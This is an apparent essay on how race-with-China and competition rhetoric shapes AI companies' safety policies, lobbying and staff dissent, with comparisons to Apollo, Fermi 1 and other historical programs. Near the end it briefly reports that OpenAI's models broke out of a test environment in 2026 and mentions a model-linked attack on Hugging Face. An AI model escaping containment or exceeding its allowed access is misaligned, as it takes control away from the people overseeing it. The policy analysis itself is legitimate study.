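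Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated recent trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that many copies could then make a decade of progress in a year, and that whoever had the resulting systems would gain a decisive military advantage. He wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. He thought the United States was ahead and would decline only if it lost that lead. Among other things, he called for much stricter security at the companies and, eventually, a government-run project.

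Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also writes about a contest between democracies and autocracies. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI to gain military superiority, then offer the benefits of AI to countries that join them. But he doesn't conclude that rules should be weaker. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he rejected the claim that state AI laws could hand China the lead and said the real danger was selling it American chips. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he wrote in June 2026 that the government should block the release of models that fail safety tests.

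| Text | Decline or race | What the author wants |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's manifesto | Decline through stagnation | Faster technology and fewer checks |
| Karp and Zamiska's book | Cultural decline and a race | Engineers who work for the military |
| Aschenbrenner's essays | A race that would end the free world if lost | Secure laboratories and a state project |
| Amodei's essays | A race between democracies and autocracies | Chip controls and mandatory testing |

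All four texts express a fear that the West could lose its position, but they recommend quite different roles for the state. Only Andreessen treats checks on technology as the main cause of decline.

### OpenAI's and Google's rules

A company's safety policy can refer to rivals in ways that loosen or tighten its own precautions. The reference to rivals in OpenAI's 2018 Charter tightened them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the Charter's promise that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

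On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). To do so, the full *Preparedness Framework* says, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

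The argument for the clause is sensible. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect people less and mainly inconvenience its customers. But several companies can reason this way at once. Suppose a reckless rival creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster, and five careful companies each add an independent 1 percent chance. The total chance is about 14.4 percent. If one of the five relaxes its safeguards and its own chance rises to 3 percent, the total becomes only 16.1 percent, which might not look like a meaningful increase. If all five do the same, the total is 22.7 percent.

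The last condition also sets a low standard, because OpenAI compares itself with the developer that behaved badly rather than with the most careful one. Requiring OpenAI to announce a change is the best protection, because critics could then challenge the change.

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon program that analyzed drone footage, Google promised not to develop weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. It dropped those promises on 4 February 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that democracies should lead it. But Google had already won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion in December 2022. Its commercial interest in military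 work therefore came before this public explanation, although Hassabis and Manyika may well have believed what they wrote.

### Anthropic gives up a promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with this commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February 2026.

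Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

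Anthropic also says that its old policy took no account of what rivals did. That slightly overstates the change, because a footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. That exception applied when a rival had behaved recklessly or was about to, whereas the new policy drops the general promise before any such case arises.

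Version 3 also contains an appendix in which rivals' conduct can make Anthropic more careful:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

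The first two promises depend on evidence that Anthropic may seldom have, since competitors keep their unreleased models and many of their precautions secret. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

The revision also strengthened some checks. Anthropic must now publish risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review them with few or no redactions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request a review and must approve the reviewers. A later change weakened internal access by guaranteeing the complete reports to only 200 employees, rather than to everyone with ordinary clearance. Together, the changes left Anthropic freer to accept risk but, on the whole, required it to disclose more about the risk it was accepting.

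Anthropic's explanation for changing its safety policy shows how political talk can affect a company's own safety rules. Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments had shifted "toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", and it listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three problems with the old policy. It had hoped to coordinate with governments on the strictest safeguards by the time they became necessary. The other two problems were not political. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and Anthropic could not meet the highest security standards on its own. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

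Critics objected mostly to the broken promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that saying so was more honest than quietly breaking them. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI called the revision the policy's most significant update so far.

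### What OpenAI asked Washington for

OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan on 13 March 2025. It wanted federal rules to override state AI laws, and in exchange companies would work with the government voluntarily. It also asked for export rules that would spread American AI abroad, faster construction of power plants and data centers, wider government use of AI, and a right to train models on copyrighted work. It described the American lead as narrow and shrinking, and cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

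The copyright request is the easiest to test because OpenAI had made it before. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 for training on its articles. In evidence to a committee of Britain's House of Lords, published in January 2024, OpenAI argued that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. In 2025 it told the White House that if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not, the race would be "effectively over". OpenAI had the same interest both times but changed its argument to suit the audience, as one would expect if it used race talk to justify a request it already wanted to make.

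The company's position on safety rules changed. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate that a federal agency license the most powerful models. Two years later, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him what a European-style system of prior approval would do to the race with China, Altman said it would be "disastrous". The change could reflect a new estimate of China's progress, a new administration, or the interests of a much larger business, but his public answers cannot show which.

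Anthropic's submission that month also stressed competition with China, but asked for government testing of powerful models, tighter chip controls and better security at AI companies. The two companies wrote to the same officials about the same rival and drew different conclusions about oversight, so fear of China does not by itself determine how much scrutiny a company wants.

### The employees' statement

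On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon do much of the work of AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI progress deliberately. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) emphasizes that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet.

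akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It contains 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total later passed 1,300, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

Seventy signatories added comments, and many described competition as a cause of danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen how the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition forced all the companies to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams had to sprint every few months to prevent new dangers. Toby Scales of Google worried about the demands of capital markets.

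Alex Zhao of OpenAI feared that the race with China would lead people to take excessive risks, and compared this to Manhattan Project scientists testing a bomb they thought might ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is unfair to those scientists, because their calculations had convinced them before the test that this was practically impossible. Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted any slowdown to be international so that the United States could keep its edge. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China was willing to cooperate.

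These employees described a fear of losing a race, which is different from believing that the United States or the West is declining. Most of them presented the fear as something that traps everyone, much as in the race model, and did not defend it.

The signatories may not be typical of their colleagues. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. Many of the rest may have agreed without signing, or may never have seen the statement. No comparable group from Elon Musk's company xAI signed.

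OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most signatures, both endorsed the statement, so employees who signed it there were not rebelling. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the first list, withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers or future employers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention.

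Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, complained that the statement was too soft. He thought that if experts disagreed as sharply about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. The blogger defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

State lawmakers who were lead authors of three laws on frontier AI challenged the decision to ask Washington first. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they urged the companies to agree among themselves on how to pace development. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, had pointed out in her comment on the statement that antitrust law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Companies that really want a joint slowdown therefore have a good reason to involve the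 government, but appealing to it also lets them carry on in the meantime.

### A resignation in September

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, announced his resignation from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

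Coxon used "civilizational" to describe the danger that AI poses to everyone. Andreessen also fears for civilization, but he thinks the threat comes from people who would slow AI down. Counting such words in company speech would not distinguish these two views.

One person's departure is weak evidence about the culture of two large companies, because people who leave in anger are likely to remember the worst. But two researchers who stayed confirmed part of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also thought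 the most senior employees were the most worried.

Coxon's complaint had precedents. Jan Leike resigned as a head of OpenAI's alignment work in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His concerns about safety led him to join Anthropic, which Coxon later left over safety concerns. Leike too signed the July statement.

Within a week, chief executives of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Just before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Yet on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than its best public one.

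### Should careful developers stay at the frontier?

Anthropic justifies racing by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, and that a company can study the dangers of the strongest models only if it has them. It also argues that customers and competitors copy good practice from leading companies, and that governments listen to important firms. On this view, a careful developer that drops out leaves the decisions to careless ones.

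Anthropic can point to some results from its scaling policy. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies, and California and New York later required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic also built better filters against requests for help with biological weapons in order to meet its own standard. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, especially the laws, which legislators had their own reasons to pass.

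The most serious objection is that every company can make the same argument. In a 2015 email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that AI development almost certainly could not be stopped, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Some of OpenAI's senior staff left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. In both cases, people worried about an unsafe race added a competitor to it. In the race model, more competitors usually mean more danger, though the founders could reply that they also made the average competitor more careful.

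Another objection is that staying at the frontier helps safety only if the company eventually uses its lead to slow down, and that otherwise its lead is no better for safety than a rival's. Anthropic's appendix answers this objection only weakly, because its conditions are so hard to meet.

One test of the argument is how companies respond to proposals that would bind everyone. A developer that cuts corners only because its rivals do should welcome such rules, since they remove the disadvantage of being careful. Amodei's call for mandatory testing fits the argument, although rivals accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would entrench its own position. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Pachocki favored binding rules that would slow every company, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator who criticizes the industry, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts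 and other states. OpenAI answered that it was preparing safeguards governments had not yet required, including public reports of serious incidents.

### Belief, money, recruitment and lobbying

Sincere belief explains some of what leaders say about foreign rivals, because a few have lost business by acting on it. Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped selling its services to companies controlled by China. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. So its talk of democracies was not simply a way to win government work. Neither decision shows that Anthropic has estimated the Chinese threat correctly.

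Business interests still predict much of what companies ask for. Amodei thinks selling advanced chips to China endangers American leadership. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks refusing to sell them endangers it, because Chinese customers will turn to local suppliers. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, and Nvidia would like to supply them. Both men may be sincere, but each one's view of the national interest matches his company's business interests.

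Commercial pressure from other American companies probably affects daily decisions about speed more than competition with China does. Altman's 2015 email named Google as the rival. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 or 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, according to the news site TechCrunch. That gave investors a reason to pay for speed even without Chinese competitors. By September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

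In recruiting, Karp and Zamiska appeal to engineers who want to serve their country, while Anthropic attracts people like Leike who are worried about safety. Such appeals need not be cynical, since people with strong convictions look for employers who share them. But they can make opinion inside a company more uniform, because people who are unconvinced leave or never apply.

There is plenty of evidence of lobbying, though some of it is indirect. By late 2025 the technology industry was spending more on lobbying than every other industry except pharmaceuticals, according to The New Republic, which attributes the growth in spending to AI. According to Weber, Andreessen's firm had spent more than $115 million on the 2026 midterm elections by May. This spending shows how much the firm wants friendly legislators, but it doesn't show that Andreessen's story about stagnation is insincere, since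 people also spend money on causes they believe in.

The evidence suggests that companies race mainly because of one another, and that talk about China has more influence in Washington than on their own safety rules. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix refer to developers anywhere and do not mention the nation's standing. Google is an exception, since its executives cited competition between countries to defend changing its weapons pledge.

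### Practice inside the companies

A safety policy does not show how managers apply it when a release is late. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders make the final decision. The document does not show how often leaders overrule the group, or how often its members soften their advice because they expect to be overruled.

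According to Nolan's July article, several outside experts thought that the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face might have reached OpenAI's highest danger level, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether they had. It paused some training and locked away the unreleased model, a substantial response, but outsiders could not tell whether its rules had required this or its leaders had chosen to do it.

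Employees know more, but have not always been free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and could threaten to take away their shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Former employees' silence before then is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

Ordinary records would settle such questions. They include the dates when safety teams received a model, the time they requested and were given, and the objections they raised before a release. NASA's review of its Apollo contractor was a record of this kind, and senators did not see it until after the Apollo 1 fire. Anthropic now promises to admit outside reviewers, who could ask for similar material but will mainly read a report the company has written about itself.

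## How far the historical cases apply to AI

An AI company resembles NASA before the Apollo 1 fire in some ways and differs from it in many others. A past program is a good guide to AI only if whatever produced its outcome is also present in AI. The Atomic Energy Commission approved Fermi 1 early largely because it had to promote reactors as well as regulate them, so that case is relevant to any agency that both promotes and regulates a technology. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are so hard to make, and their success is a guide only for technologies that need an equally scarce ingredient.

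### Programs that history forgets

Disasters lead to inquiries, so historians have far more to read about them than about hurried programs that went well. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hurried programs and 50 of 1,000 careful ones ended in disaster. If historians study every disaster but only one in ten of the other programs, their books will cover 190 hurried programs, of which 53 percent were disasters, and 145 careful ones, of which 34 percent were. Readers will greatly overestimate the danger of both. They will also conclude that haste made disaster about one and a half times as likely, although it actually doubled the risk.

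Programs that governments rejected are even easier to forget. The researcher Matthijs Maas points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. People often assume afterwards that a rejected technology could never have worked. Forgetting these decisions makes races look unavoidable. If people also forget the quiet successes, races look more dangerous than they were.

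AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* covers valuable technologies that people chose to forgo. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and activists have largely kept it from being researched. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts credits strong social norms and the caution of regulators, who are blamed more for harm they allow than for benefits they delay. It also acknowledges that much of the benefit would have gone to the public, so perhaps no company or government had a strong incentive to proceed. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much more of the value they create.

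Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build, had no profitable uses along the way, belonged to a single institution and was disliked by the public. The American supersonic airliner met most of these conditions. AI companies sell each model while they build the next one, and several compete, so the airliner, the most successful refusal among the historical cases, is also one of the least like AI. AI comes closest to meeting the condition of public dislike.

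Little is known about refusals to develop AI systems. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined abandoned AI projects using an incident database and a survey of practitioners, because earlier work had concentrated on systems withdrawn after release. The survey matters more because the database is likely to miss projects that a careful manager stopped early.

### Listing likenesses and differences

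In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a method for officials who compare a present situation with a past one. As Donato explains in *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), officials should first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They should then list its similarities to and differences from the past case. May advised them to keep talking if they could not find at least three of each. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change their minds. Those who presume that a year's delay would give China a lasting lead in AI should be able to answer that question.

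Neustadt and May's best example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A comparison with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade President Kennedy not to bomb Cuba without warning, and his advisers dropped less useful comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade.

In *Knowledge for Statecraft*, the political scientist Alexander George (1999) objected that Neustadt and May warned against relying on one parallel but did not explain how to learn from many. He proposed asking the same questions of every case to find the conditions under which a policy tends to succeed or fail. The table below compares seven cases on four questions.

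| Case | Decline claim | Change in scrutiny | Outcome | What later restored or reduced scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | The Soviet lead in space would become permanent | No check removed, but NASA judged its own safety under a deadline | Three deaths in 1967, then nine crews to the Moon and back | The fire brought a safety office and an outside panel; NASA later cut safety staff |
| Fermi 1 | Losing the reactor race would cost America its standing | The regulator issued a permit despite its advisers' doubts | Partial meltdown in 1966, nobody hurt | Congress strengthened the advisers in 1957 and created a separate regulator in 1974; a 2025 order told it to shrink the advisory committee |
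| Windscale | Britain needed the hydrogen bomb to recover its standing | No outside inspector; the prime minister withheld the inquiry's report | Fire in 1957, perhaps 240 cancers | A 1959 licensing law, which did not cover Windscale |
| French reactors | France had to regain its greatness | The safety office sat in the ministry that wanted the reactors | 58 reactors, no accident that killed members of the public | An independent authority in 2006 |
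| U.S. supersonic airliner | America would lose its lead in aviation | Officials let the noise limits slip | Congress ended the program in 1971 | A 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, which a 2025 order told the FAA to repeal |
| Biotechnology | Japan might overtake America, though officials mostly defended a lead | Permits for many field trials, but voluntary consultation on most foods | No evidence of riskier foods, some escapes of unapproved crops | Foreign regulators examined the crops too |
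| Aircraft certification | Slow approvals would cost exports and jobs, a competitiveness argument | Congress pushed the FAA to delegate more | 346 deaths in two crashes | A 2020 law tightened delegation; regulators and Congress later relaxed some limits |

Governments added checks after deaths in the Apollo program and on Boeing aircraft, and after the Windscale reactor fire. France and American biotechnology had no comparable disaster, and independent checks there came late or largely from abroad. Fermi 1 is an exception, since Congress acted nine years before the meltdown. If scrutiny usually returns because of visible failures, the visibility of AI's failures matters a great deal.

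### Who runs AI and who can stop it

Public agencies ran Apollo, Windscale and the French reactor program, and public money paid for the supersonic airliner, but private companies dominate AI. Chesterman (*Silicon Sovereigns*, 2025) notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked in 2022. Congress stopped the supersonic airliner by refusing a year's funding, but it cannot stop an AI company that way, because investors and customers supply the money.

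Boeing is the closest match in ownership, but it had a regulator that could ground its aircraft. The United States has no comparable agency for AI. In that respect an American AI developer is closer to NASA in 1966, which decided for itself whether a test was dangerous. The voluntary accord of September 2026 adds independent auditors, but each company hires its own, much as Boeing chose the staff who approved its designs for the FAA. Chesterman finds that most governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. So the competitiveness argument, which weakened existing regulators in other cases, may have kept some AI regulators from being created.

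### Failures, short leads and containment

When an airliner crashes, everyone knows within hours. Some AI failures are almost as obvious, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, whose staff had strong reason to look for the intruder. But nobody may notice when software wrongly rejects a job applicant or a chatbot helps someone commit a crime. Governments that wait for a visible disaster will probably respond to sudden AI accidents but miss slow or scattered harm.

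The United States kept its lead in large airliners for decades after Congress canceled the supersonic airliner, but its lead in AI is only months long. A one-year pause in the United States alone is therefore more likely to lose the lead in AI, though losing it may matter less than losing a race for the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The article concedes that superintelligence might be an exception.

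The building around Fermi 1 held in the radioactive material, and airlines could park the 737 MAX. A government can sometimes withdraw an AI model too, as Washington did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to take two models offline. But it can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this easy copying with the rare materials and complex plants that nuclear fission requires. Engineered crops are a better comparison because they can also multiply after release. Unapproved engineered rice turned up in the American harvest after field trials had ended. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests rules like those for genetic engineering if AI proves dangerous and easy to obtain. If AI instead needs costly equipment that inspectors can monitor, the paper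 suggests an international system like the nuclear one.

Controlling equipment may not remain a reliable way to control AI. American data centers hold most AI chips, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that smaller countries are acquiring more of them and that companies keep publishing ways to train models across scattered sites. Nobody knows how far chips can spread before governments lose the ability to restrain AI. AI Impacts also argues that the danger from reactors grew with the number built, while a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, AI would need a better safety record than nuclear power's.

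The Apollo astronauts knew that their work was dangerous, but the people living near Windscale had not agreed to any risk. Most of the 737 MAX victims could not vote for the American legislators who had encouraged regulators to delegate certification work to Boeing. AI could expose many more people to risks they have no say in. Chesterman cites a United Nations advisory body that examined some of the main international efforts to govern AI and found that seven rich countries had joined all of them, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

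### What researchers do with the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the technology, security between rival states, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that many authors used the analogy for purposes other than finding a nuclear institution to copy, and identified three such purposes.

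The nuclear analogy gives researchers concepts they can adapt to AI. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for instance, turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters any country from seizing a dominant lead. The analogy also helps researchers anticipate mistakes. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic materials in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a plan to freeze the present ranking in AI the same way. Finally, the analogy makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up control of the most powerful weapon in the world.

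One of the warnings applies directly to racing to build AI. Hatz describes Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded from this that rivals would stay close behind even a very secretive AI project. That would leave little time for safety work at the end, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a lead now and use it to be cautious later.

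Hatz included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history and engaged closely with a nuclear case. That was sensible for a survey of lessons, but writers who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to qualify, so her sample is poor evidence of how useful the comparison is.

Critics say the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is misleading. AI Frontiers argues that AI has thousands of ordinary uses and no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, since developers can partly replace advanced chips with better algorithms. It favors regulatory models such as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Such thinking has already appeared in a dispute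 over who should control AI. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), reasoned that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the American military, which would give the government an incentive to destroy it.

Hatz replies that differences can be instructive because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Researchers at RWTH Aachen, a German university, add that the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the future of nuclear energy as policymakers are about AI's today. The critics also rely on analogies when they recommend drug and aviation regulators as models. Their objections are strongest against copying the controls on nuclear materials and hardly affect the lesson of Fermi 1, which depends on how an agency behaves when it has two jobs.

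### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use nuclear history to criticize AI companies. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both measure the risks and decide which to accept, and use an arms race with China to justify accepting more risk.

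Khlaaf and Myers West contrast the companies' promises with established safety engineering. Engineers rate a protective device, such as an emergency shutdown system, by how often it fails when needed. The lowest of four standard levels allows up to one failure in ten uses, and the highest allows no more than one in 10,000. A "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets such a target in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term without the numbers, promising for example that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one. They call this "safety revisionism". OpenAI's clause about rivals fits their complaint, because an engineer's target for a shutdown system does not change when another factory's system is less reliable.

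Their history is too favorable to the nuclear age. The Fermi 1 permit, for instance, was a poor example of democratic deliberation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not publish numerical safety goals until 1983, four years after Three Mile Island. Starr was working on commercial reactors when he developed his ideas, and he proposed a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. So in nuclear power too, a technologist with a stake in the industry helped set the threshold.

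Khlaaf and Myers West also treat AI that acts on its own as a largely speculative danger, a view that became harder to defend after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026. But they are right that safety depends on use. Engineers could set failure limits for software that helps run a power grid or identifies military targets, because they can define a failure and count how often it happens. Nobody can yet do this for the loss of control over a very capable general-purpose model. Any estimate of that risk would have as little basis as the accident odds that Brookhaven's researchers distrusted in 1957, so a regulator would have to limit what developers may do before anyone could say how much risk remained.
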